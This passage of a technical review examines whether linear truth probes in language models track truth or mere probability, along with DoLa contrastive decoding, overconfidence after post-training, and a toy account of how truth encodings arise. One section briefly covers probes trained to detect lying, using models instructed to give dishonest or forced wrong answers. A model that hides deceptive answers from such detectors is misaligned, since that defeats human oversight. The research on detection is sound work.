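The conclusion is sound, but the dataset tests a narrow form of probability. Texts in the "likely" set end at the surprising token, while a truth probe uses the vector at the punctuation after the statement, which comes later than any surprising word. A model could represent the improbability of a whole sentence along a different direction from the improbability of the current token. The failure of the "likely" probes therefore shows only that one probability direction is not the truth direction. The negated statements are a more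 general test, because they are evidence against any signal that tracks the probability of the sentence.

### Steering toward "likely"

The same dataset also produced contrary evidence. The mass-mean direction from the "likely" data was learned from sweater reports and programming questions, with no truth labels, yet it worked surprisingly well at changing how the model judged Spanish translations. In the 13B model, its normalized effect was 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false, where 1 means complete success.

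In the 70B model, the baseline's effect was 0.68 from false to true and 0.27 from true to false. Marks and Tegmark call this baseline surprisingly good but still weaker than truth directions. That is clearly right from true to false, where every truth direction reached at least 0.89. From false to true, however, the baseline beat every truth direction they tested on that model except the mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations, which reached 0.81.

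They tentatively attribute this to the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the Spanish statements, the only ones they used for steering. The correlation could matter if the model relied on plausibility to assign labels. Its prompt contained two labeled examples, "fruta" means "goat" (false) and "carne" means "meat" (true). Both fit the rule "label the expected translation TRUE", so a model that followed this rule would respond to a push toward "likely". Steering the negated Spanish statements would test this, since the rule gives mostly wrong labels there.

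The "likely" direction may also contain a component of truth. An improbable last word often makes a sentence wrong as well as surprising. Suppose, as an invented example, that a statement's vector has one coordinate for truth and one for plausibility, each either 0.5 or −0.5, and that the model's label depends only on truth. Let the "likely" direction be $(0.7, 3)$. Adding it to a false statement moves the truth coordinate from −0.5 to 0.2, which is 70 percent of the way to a true one. As a classifier, the same direction gives a true but implausible statement

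$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 3 \times (-0.5) = -1.15$$

and a false but plausible one 1.15, so it gets all such statements wrong. A direction can therefore be a bad classifier and still steer well.

This would also help explain why the logistic regression direction from the "likely" data had little effect in the 13B model (0.05 and 0.08). Steering with the mass-mean direction adds the full difference between the two class means. The scaling rule sets the length of the logistic regression step to the component of that difference along the probe's direction, so the step is never longer and may be much shorter. Marks and Tegmark leave open why the mass-mean effect is so strong. At a minimum, the effect means that successful steering on affirmative statements does not show that the direction represents truth.

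### Data in which the false answer is more probable

Older datasets made the problem worse by using absurd falsehoods. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* gives an example from Azaria and Mitchell's data, a statement that zebras fly. To avoid such cases, the paper inserts every alternative value into the sentence, scores each version with the model under study, and favors false statements that the model rates as more probable. It also discards a fact if the true version is not among the more probable candidates, to leave out facts the model hasn't learned. The more plausible falsehoods make the test harder, but this filter still favors true statements that are probable.

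von Klinski and colleagues went further and reversed the relationship completely. Their prompt sets up a game of simple questions about numbers, such as whether 11 is prime, in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. After 16 rounds, nearly all with false answers, they insert either the true or the false answer to a new question and apply the probe. The false answer was more probable in every pair. Its average log-probability was −0.001, against −4.383 for the true one, which corresponds to about 99.9 percent and 1.2 percent. A probe that read probability would have an AUROC of 0 on this test, because it would rank every false answer above every true one.

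| Training data of the probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statements in chat format, plus questions with forced wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

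The probes in the first two rows were trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish translations, both affirmative and negated. In Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, these probes rank the true answer higher even though the model is almost certain to give the false one. This is the most direct evidence that a model's truth judgment can differ from its confidence in an answer, because the probability here is that of the answer itself. On Gemma 4, the plain-text probe does poorly but the chat-format probe separates the answers almost perfectly, so the poor result doesn't show that the model lacks this distinction. The probes in the third row score near 0.5, so they aren't simply tracking probability, which would put them near 0.

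However, the prompt is flawed because it states the correct answer before each answer being tested, in a line such as "Factual assessment: Yes." A probe could pass by detecting whether the answer agrees with that line. The test therefore shows that the probes do not depend on the model's output probability, but it does not show that they use facts the model learned in training.

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. Its training data include questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, preceded by an instruction to answer "No" whatever the question. The model puts more than 99 percent of the probability for the two answers on the false one, but the researchers label "Yes" as the honest answer. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to grammar, with probes fitted to improbable grammatical sentences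 and probable ungrammatical ones. If a probe depends on probability, this kind of training should make it fail on ordinary sentences. The new truth probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the role-play answers in all three models, so its direction also works outside the contrived questions.

A probe that passes the likelihood test can still respond to related properties instead of truth. In another test, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, the question is 7 + 6, and the two candidates are "(13)" and "[11]". The plain-text truth probe almost always scored the wrong number in the right brackets higher, with an AUROC of 0.07 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 on Gemma 3 27B. Von Klinski and colleagues interpret this as a confusion of truth with following instructions. But an answer in the wrong brackets is presumably also improbable, so the test the probe failed may partly be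 another test of likelihood.

### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied whether truth remains recoverable when the whole text becomes less probable. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, a "Yoda" word order, negation and machine translation. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

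where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. For OLMo, a model with public training data, the researchers confirmed that perplexity is closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data.

Earlier work had tested old probes on new text, so failures could have come from either the probe or the model. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered dataset. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell steadily as average perplexity rose. The AUROC of P(True) fell faster than that of either activation probe. Scores fell at similar rates for most of the ten models, but they hardly fell for Gemma-3 4B and fell most for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. Restricting the MMLU exam to questions the model had answered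 correctly raised the scores but did not slow the decline.

This isn't evidence that the probes were detecting probability rather than truth. Typos make true and false statements alike less probable, so they don't favor either class. They can also prevent the model from recognizing a statement's subject, which leaves it no basis for a judgment. Perplexity also doesn't reliably predict how much the AUROC will fall. Translation into French or Spanish greatly reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, while negation changed neither perplexity nor the nonlinear probe's AUROC. The AUROC also held up better on some topics that were less familiar to begin with, such as electrical engineering, than on US history.

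The finding does limit how general the truth signal can be. If the signal weakens when a sentence is misspelled or reordered, the vector does not contain a judgment of the fact that is independent of its wording. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are artificial. Natural paraphrases would be a better test, but they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

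### What comes before the statement

A sentence's probability depends on the text before it, and so does its score along a truth direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this with science questions in which background facts, each marked "correct" or "incorrect", precede a proposed answer. One logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, trained without background facts, scored answers that the facts support at 0.78 on average when the facts were marked correct and 0.59 when they were marked incorrect. For answers that the facts contradict, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41.

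Some of this is reasonable, since a reader should also update on relevant evidence. But the probes responded to irrelevant text as well. To measure this, the researchers divided the shift caused by an irrelevant premise by the shift caused by the relevant one:

$$\frac{\left|p(h \mid \text{irrelevant premise}) - p(h)\right|}{\left|p(h \mid \text{relevant premise}) - p(h)\right|}$$

where $p(h)$ is the probe's score for the answer on its own. A probe for truth should give 0. Probes trained without premises often came out near 1, so a string of random characters moved the score about as much as a relevant fact. Training with premises brought the ratio down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for random characters on the science questions. The model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" had ratios of 0.96 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so the problem isn't peculiar to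 probes.

Descriptions of a speaker can have an even larger effect. In a test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt introduces a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her. On Gemma 4 31B, the plain-text truth probe had an AUROC of 0.001, meaning it almost always ranked the answers Nora believes above the correct ones. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.91. The chat-format version, trained on the same facts, showed the reverse pattern, with 0.00 on Gemma 3 and 1.00 on Gemma 4. The property a probe tracks can evidently depend on details as small as the format of its training examples.

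Role-play can also leave the scores almost unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, and the model took on the character's identity in 98 percent of its replies. The truth scores of false claims from the character's era rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. This suggests that making a model more likely to speak in a certain way need not change its truth scores much. The authors acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, and they did not compare probe scores with how probable each claim became after fine-tuning.

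### How far the two come apart

There is strong evidence that truth probes detect more than probability when the statements are short, unambiguous and about well-known facts, the training data include negations, and the vectors come from middle layers. This evidence comes from LLaMA-2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 billion. For short answers that the model is very unlikely to give, there is also evidence from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models, but the prompt contained the correct answer. Probability and association remain possible explanations for probes that are trained only on affirmative statements or use vectors from early layers.

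Even in the favorable cases, a probe score can't be assumed to be independent of probability, because the "likely" direction changes the model's labels and irrelevant text changes the scores. None of these experiments measures how much of an ordinary probe score comes from truth and how much from probability. For affirmative statements, where truth and probability nearly always agree, a high score is weak evidence that the probe provides any information beyond answer confidence.

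## What does contrasting layers do to a model's confidence in a token?

Contrastive decoding changes a model's output token by token, whereas a truth probe only reads its activations. The original method, from 2022, used two models and favored tokens to which a strong "expert" gave much higher probability than a weak "amateur" did. In *DoLa* ("Decoding by Contrasting Layers"), Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a single model, with the final layer as the expert and an earlier layer as the amateur. They hoped that facts enter the prediction mostly in the later layers, so that what the final layer adds would tend to be factual. DoLa needs no labels or extra training, and in their tests it made generation only 1 to 8 percent slower.

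### The algorithm

Let $q_N$ be the ordinary next-token distribution from the final layer $N$. To choose each token, DoLa first computes a vocabulary readout $q_j$ for each candidate layer $j$. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one block of the network (for example, layers 16 to 31 of a 32-layer model), which is chosen using a validation set.

DoLa then picks the candidate whose readout differs most from the final distribution. The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

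$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t q_N(t)\ln\frac{q_N(t)}{m(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t q_j(t)\ln\frac{q_j(t)}{m(t)}$$

where $m$ is the average of the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. Call the chosen layer $M$. The reasoning is that a large divergence means the model changed its prediction substantially after that layer.

Next comes a cutoff. DoLa keeps only tokens with at least 0.1 times the final-layer probability of the top token. Without it, a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat every sensible candidate. Each remaining token gets the contrast score

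$$C(t) = \log \frac{q_N(t)}{q_M(t)}$$

and a softmax over these scores gives the new distribution. Since the softmax undoes the logarithm, the new probabilities are just the ratios, rescaled to add up to one:

$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{q_N(t)/q_M(t)}{\sum_{v \text{ kept}} q_N(v)/q_M(v)}$$

When generating text, Chuang and colleagues also lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, because they found that DoLa sometimes repeats itself.

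They chose the layer anew at every token because of a pattern they saw in LLaMA-7B. They asked the model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and compared each layer's readout with the final one as it answered. The readouts were still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but had settled by the middle of the network for words like "was" and words copied from the question.

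### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Washington State is". Seattle is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Olympia. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 13% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 87% |

The cutoff is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, and we assume that no other token reaches it. Plain decoding, which takes the most probable token, outputs "Seattle". DoLa outputs "Olympia" because the probability of "Olympia" rose sixfold while that of "Seattle" fell slightly.

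If the names are swapped, the earlier layer gives Olympia 0.50 and Seattle 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.30. Plain decoding now correctly picks Olympia, but DoLa gives Seattle 87 percent. DoLa's formula doesn't depend on which token is true, so it boosts a misconception whose probability rises in the later layers as much as it would a fact. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation a model acquired in training, but this example shows a worse failure, in which the contrast turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

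The contrast score therefore measures how much a token's probability rose between two layers. DoLa computes this score before the statement is finished. For "The capital of Washington State is Olympia.", it scores "Olympia" before adding the word to the text, whereas a truth probe would take its vector after the full sentence.

The new percentages are not confidence in the usual sense either, because the final layer's own preference largely drops out. Add a third token, Tacoma, with 0.05 in the final layer and 0.002 in the earlier one. It barely passes the cutoff, but its ratio is 25, so DoLa gives it 78 percent. The general formula for contrastive decoding in Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, is more cautious. It adds the difference between the two sets of raw scores to the final ones instead of replacing them. In terms of probabilities, each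 token's weight is then

$$\frac{q_N(t)^{1+a}}{q_M(t)^{a}}$$

where $a$ sets the strength. With $a = 1$, Olympia gets 52 percent, Tacoma 36 and Seattle 12.

At the other extreme, DoLa doesn't change the top token when the model is already confident. If that token has a probability above $1/1.1$, or about 91 percent, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of its probability. None of them passes the cutoff, so DoLa picks the top token regardless of its ratio. Chuang and colleagues intended this, because an easy token that the early layers already predicted would otherwise get a low score.

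### Results on the first LLaMA models

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice form has two metrics. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model scores the single correct option highest. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to the true answers when a question has several true and several false ones. In FACTOR, the model picks the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. The table gives the scores for LLaMA-7B, in percent.

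| Test | Plain decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 | 32.2 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 | 63.8 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers judged truthful | 30.4 | 42.1 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers judged truthful and informative | 26.9 | 40.8 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 | 10.5 |

DoLa's free-form answers were nearly as good as those from inference-time intervention, which relies on labeled data. In one example from LLaMA-33B, plain decoding gave July 4, 1776, as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, while DoLa gave the correct date, August 2.

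In the 7B model, the gain in truthful answers can't come from a change in how often the model declines to answer. Replies of "I have no comment" count as truthful, but the model gave them only 2.9 percent of the time without DoLa. DoLa made the 33B model more useful mainly by making it answer more often. Its "I have no comment" replies fell from 38.1 to 8.2 percent, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7 to 49.1 percent, even though the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent.

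On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, the method lowered accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0 to 22.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models don't learn enough facts for their layers to differ in a useful way.

### Why MC2 rose so much

About half of the largest gain in the table, 23 points over plain decoding on MC2, comes from leaving out the final softmax, which would have renormalized the contrasted scores. Chuang and colleagues left it out only for the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, because the results were better without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B scored 52.2 on MC2 instead of 63.8.

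To see how this can happen, take an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Without the softmax, its score is the sum of its tokens' contrast scores. With it, each step also subtracts a normalizing term:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(a_i), \qquad S_{\text{norm}}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ C(a_i) - \log Z_i \right]$$

Here $Z_i$ is the sum of the ratios of all the tokens that pass the cutoff at step $i$. MC2 is the sum of $e^{S}$ over the true answers, divided by its sum over all answers. If every answer were one token long, $Z_1$ would be the same for all and would cancel. $Z_i$ affects MC2 because answers differ in length and because different openings lead to different values of $Z_i$ at later steps.

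As an invented example, suppose a true answer has four tokens with a ratio of 2 each, a false answer has two tokens with a ratio of 3 each, and $Z$ is 5 at every step. Without the softmax, the weights are $2^4 = 16$ and $3^2 = 9$, so MC2 is 64 percent. With it, the weights are $0.4^4 = 0.026$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so MC2 is 7 percent. The model would generate the same text in both cases, because the softmax never changes the order of the candidates for the next token. MC2 changes because extra tokens can raise an answer's total when it is a sum of contrast scores, which can be positive, but can only lower it when it is a sum of log-probabilities, which are never positive.

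The 63.8 is therefore not the share of probability that any distribution assigns to true answers. MC2 also has a weakness unrelated to DoLa. On a question with three true and two false answers, a method that scores all five equally gets 60 percent, while a model that puts 90 percent on one false answer gets at most 10 percent. A method can thus raise MC2 by flattening the scores, without getting better at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

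MC1 depends only on which answer the model ranks first, and the softmax hardly affects it. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 25.6 to 31.9 with the softmax and 32.2 without it. But in the three larger LLaMA models, MC1 changed by between −1.2 and +0.6 points while MC2 rose by 13 to 22. DoLa moved a lot of weight toward true answers in these models without ranking the correct answer first much more often. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) later reran DoLa on LLaMA-7B in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* and got an MC2 of 56.5 and an MC1 of 34.6, which is further evidence that the size of the MC2 gain depends on the implementation.

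### What the earlier layer contributes

One comparison by Chuang and colleagues fits poorly with the explanation for DoLa, which is that the contrast removes a plausible but less factual prediction held in the earlier layer. They contrasted the final layer with layer 0 alone. The vector at layer 0 is just the embedding of the latest token, so its readout is the same for every question that ends in that token and can't contain a naive guess about the answer. Yet in LLaMA-7B this version scored 61.7 on MC2 and 31.6 on MC1, almost as high as full DoLa.

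Most of the gain on this test therefore doesn't require subtracting an immature belief. Dividing by the layer 0 readout may instead correct for how common certain words are. This would resemble the correction by Holtzman and colleagues, who divide an answer's probability by its probability after a short, neutral prompt. Nobody has tested this explanation for DoLa.

Choosing the layer by divergence isn't always best. Always contrasting with layer 30 gave LLaMA-7B an MC2 of 68.3 and an MC1 of 34.5, both higher than with the dynamic choice. But the best fixed layer varies between datasets. It was layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another. Picking layers at random lowered the 13B model's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 61.1 to 53.8 percent, although it slightly raised the 7B model's.

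In newer models there may be almost nothing to subtract. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the choice by divergence collapses to the lowest layer on offer. It was consistently layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the network and layer 0 when they were the lower half. They also measured the entropy of the early readout on 1,000 trivia questions,

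$$H = -\sum_t p(t) \ln p(t)$$

which is larger the more evenly a distribution is spread. The final distribution had an average entropy of 1.37 and the early one 11.75. This model has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the maximum is $\ln 128{,}256 = 11.76$, and the early readout was practically uniform. Of its 25 most probable tokens, on average fewer than one was also in the final layer's top 25.

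If $q_M$ is the same for every token, dividing by it only multiplies all the final probabilities by one constant. The softmax then removes the constant, leaving the original distribution restricted to tokens above the cutoff. In the Washington example, Seattle would keep its lead, 60 percent to 40. DoLa can use only what the output head decodes, and the output head often fails to decode middle layers, so layer 16 may contain information about the answer even if its readout is flat.

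### Later variants

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *PruneCD* mostly fit this account. Here too the numbers are percentages.

| Test | Plain decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers judged truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers judged informative | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
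| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

DoLa's scores are within two points of plain decoding's everywhere except on the free answers. There, the share of untruthful answers nearly doubled, from 11 to 21 percent, while the share of informative answers rose from 42.0 to 66.5 percent. The share that were both truthful and informative also rose. It was at most 42.0 percent under plain decoding, because no more than that were informative, and at least 79.1 + 66.5 − 100 = 45.6 percent under DoLa, because 79.1 percent were truthful and 66.5 percent were informative. DoLa had also increased both the false answers and the truthful, informative ones in LLaMA-33B.

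It's odd that dividing by a nearly uniform distribution changed these answers so much. The repetition penalty may be partly responsible. It lowers the scores of words already in the text, including those in "I have no comment", the answer the model is instructed in the prompt to give unless it is certain. Neither paper reports a test of the penalty on this task.

PruneCD, proposed by Yu and colleagues, gets its weaker distribution by running the model to the end but skipping a few layers, such as 6, 7, 9 and 12, instead of stopping early. To choose these layers, the researchers removed one layer at a time and picked those whose removal lowered the MC1 score most on a validation set. The resulting distribution is much more usable, with an entropy of 2.27 and 15.5 of its top 25 tokens in common with the full model. It is closer to the wrong but plausible competitor assumed in the Washington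 example.

PruneCD beat plain decoding on every test in the table, but the gain on TriviaQA was only half a point, or about 55 of 11,313 questions. The gain was larger on TruthfulQA, which the researchers also used to choose the layers. The jump in the free answers needs particular caution because Yu and colleagues report that PruneCD often produces "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, and that the automatic judges rate such replies as both truthful and informative. The 4.3-point gain on GSM8K is more convincing, but GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning, so the contrast apparently doesn't act specifically on factual recall.

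Yu and colleagues also tested two methods that use changes inside the model but don't subtract an early layer's readout. Activation Decoding adjusts token probabilities by the entropy of activations, and END adjusts them by how sharply a token's probability grows across the layers. On TriviaQA, Activation Decoding scored 67.4 percent and END 67.1, compared with 67.0 for plain decoding. END had no public code, so they tested their own version.

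Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's formula and changed only how the layer is chosen, basing the choice on attention, the weights with which each layer draws on earlier positions in the text. One of their rules picks the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the final layer's. Another picks the layer whose attention is concentrated on the fewest tokens. On LLaMA-7B, the second rule raised the MC2 score from 56.5 to 62.8 but lowered MC1 from 34.6 to 33.4. On LLaMA-13B, the first rule raised MC1 by 1.7 points and MC2 by 2.5. On Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, no rule beat DoLa by more than half a point on any TruthfulQA measure. In LLaMA-7B, both DoLa and the first rule mostly chose the shallowest layers available, much as Yu and colleagues had found in Llama-3.1.

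DoLa itself still helped in this study, raising the MC1 score of Mistral-7B from 30.8 to 35.1 percent and that of Gemma-7B from 31.5 to 36.8 percent. Yu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of a later Mistral-7B and found that DoLa lowered its score from 47.1 to 44.3 percent. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that training after pretraining may affect whether DoLa helps.

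### Confidence after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning worsens calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects wrong answers. They asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions. Each pair consisted of a pretrained base model and its instruction-tuned version, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a wrong answer a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, while the instruction-tuned models made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

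The exact multiples are uncertain because the counts vary within the paper. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, for example, it gives 1,366 confident errors in one place and 1,630 in another. Throughout the paper, though, the tuned models make more confident errors than their base models. The chat format alone doesn't explain the increase, because the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models when given a bare question without it.

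For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, all the intermediate stages of training are public, so Huang and colleagues could follow the change step by step.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 3.63 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 13.3% | 1.16% | 2.82 |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.79% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.83% | 1.94 |

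Confidence in right answers grew too, but more slowly. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4 to 13 percent.

Huang and colleagues blame the training objective, especially in preference training, where the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. The standard loss is $-\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much further the model favors the better response than it did before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. Its slope,

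$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta \Delta)$$

is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a larger gap always reduces the loss, even when the model has no information that supports the preferred response. The slope does shrink toward zero as the gap grows. And the formula covers only the training pairs, so it doesn't prove that answers to unrelated factual questions will become more confident. The researchers tested the idea by capping $\Delta$ during further training of Mistral-7B. After one pass through the data, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4 percent. After eight passes it reduced them by 35 percent, from 2,409 to 1,559. The cap clearly helps against overtraining, but explains little about an ordinary single pass.

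They then used vocabulary readouts to see where in the network the confidence appears. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two highest raw scores stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then grew past 4 within three layers. DoLa's contrast favors this kind of late increase. But the curves for confident right answers and confident wrong answers were nearly the same in both the base model and the tuned one, partly because the researchers had selected both groups for high final confidence. Still, among such answers, a late rise in probability is not evidence that the answer is true.

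### Can the contrast undo confident errors?

Huang and colleagues tested this on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, using 24 configurations that varied the earlier layer and the strength of the contrast. None produced a meaningful net gain. The researchers considered a configuration usable only if it preserved at least 97 percent of the right answers, and the best usable one corrected 4 errors and lost no right answers. Another, which contrasted the final layer of Mistral-7B with layer 20, corrected 22 errors but lost 16 right answers. The worst used the next-to-last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and lost 198 of the 200 right answers.

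These were not tests of DoLa exactly. The researchers subtracted a fraction of a fixed layer's raw scores,

$$\tilde{z} = z_N - c\, z_{\text{mid}}$$

whereas DoLa corresponds to $c = 1$, chooses the layer by divergence and applies the cutoff. With the cutoff, most of the ruined answers would have survived, because a token above 91 percent has no competitors left.

For the same reason, however, DoLa could not have corrected many of the errors. A token passes the cutoff only if its raw score is within $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ of the highest. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the first token of the true answer scored 9.8 below the highest on average. Even when it was among the five most probable tokens, it usually scored 3 to 10 below.

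Loosening the cutoff would not be enough. If the earlier layer's scores for two candidates differ by at most $d$, the subtraction can change the gap between them by at most $c\,d$. Huang and colleagues estimate this maximum change at 0.3 to 0.6 for obscure facts, against a final gap of 3.8 or more. Yu and colleagues described the same flat early readout, but here the gap to close is also large.

A larger comparison on 4,422 questions gave similar results. On an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, layer contrast removed 8.3 percent of the confident errors and kept 97.1 percent of the right answers. On Llama-3.1-8B it removed 3.4 percent of the errors, but a control run with plain decoding removed 3.2 percent, so nearly all of that reduction was noise. On Qwen3-8B it removed 5.7 percent of the errors but kept only 80.5 percent of the right answers.

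Even after post-training, most errors fall below the 0.95 threshold, including about 90 percent of the wrong answers from the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Below that threshold, other candidates more often pass the cutoff, giving DoLa alternatives to choose from. For errors in general, the best evidence on a recent model is the TriviaQA result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DoLa improved accuracy by 0.3 points.

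## How could a model build a truth judgment out of factual recall?

The factual recall that a model uses to choose an answer could also help it judge a finished statement. To judge "The capital of France is Rome", a model could recall "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and compare it with "Rome". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that truth directions can arise in this way, because matches and mismatches leave different patterns in the residual stream that a linear probe can distinguish.

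Recall alone is enough to predict "Paris", so the account also has to explain why training on next-word prediction would produce the comparison. Ravfogel and colleagues start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

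### What a model gains by tracking truth

To test the idea, the researchers generated artificial texts of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute $g(x)$. For each text, the generator sets a hidden variable $T$ to 1 with probability $\rho$. If $T$ is 1, both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". If $T$ is 0, the generator picks both at random from the set $A$ of all attributes, which might give "France, Rome, Japan, Oslo". The model doesn't receive $T$ as input, and the texts don't differ in style, so it can infer $T$ only from whether $y$ matches $g(x)$.

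Suppose the model has memorized every correct attribute and must now predict $y'$. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual token. A model that ignores $T$ does best by giving $g(x')$ a probability of about $\rho$ and spreading the rest over all attributes. If $A$ is large, this costs $-\log \rho$ on a true text and $\log|A| - \log(1-\rho)$ on a false one. A model that has worked out $T$ pays 0 on a true text and $\log|A|$ on a false one. The average saving is

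$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is the binary entropy of the truth rate. It peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are true. At $\rho = 0.99$, the value in most of the experiments, it is only 0.08 bits. More than four fifths of that comes from the rare false texts, which save the model 6.6 bits each, compared with 0.014 bits for each true one.

### How a true statement cancels out

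In the simplest version of the model, every token has a coordinate of its own, so one can read off what training has produced. A single attention layer averages over the tokens so far and applies a trained matrix $W$. Write $e_x$ for the coordinate that marks token $x$ in the input, and $u_y$ for the one that raises the probability of $y$ as the next token. After training, $W$ had roughly this structure, with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

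$$W e_x = -\alpha\, e_x + \beta\, u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta\, u_y$$

Here $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. "France" subtracts its own marker and adds support for "Paris". "Paris" adds the marker for France and subtracts the support for "Paris". In the text "France, Paris" the four terms cancel. In "France, Rome" they leave

$$-\alpha\, e_{\text{France}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{Italy}} + \beta\, u_{\text{Paris}} - \beta\, u_{\text{Rome}}$$

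so the vector is longer after a false statement than after a true one.

The next step is normalization, a standard part of transformers that divides a vector by its length. This example sets $\alpha = \beta = 3$, uses the vector at "Japan", where the model has to predict the last token, and leaves out any other terms. After a true statement, the vector consists of a marker for the third position and support for "Tokyo", each of size 1. After a false statement, it also contains the four leftover terms, each of size 1. The probabilities below are for a vocabulary of 20 subjects and 20 attributes. With this vocabulary, the toy model multiplies the normalized scores by about 9.1 before the softmax.

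| | After "France, Paris, Japan" | After "France, Rome, Japan" |
|---|---|---|
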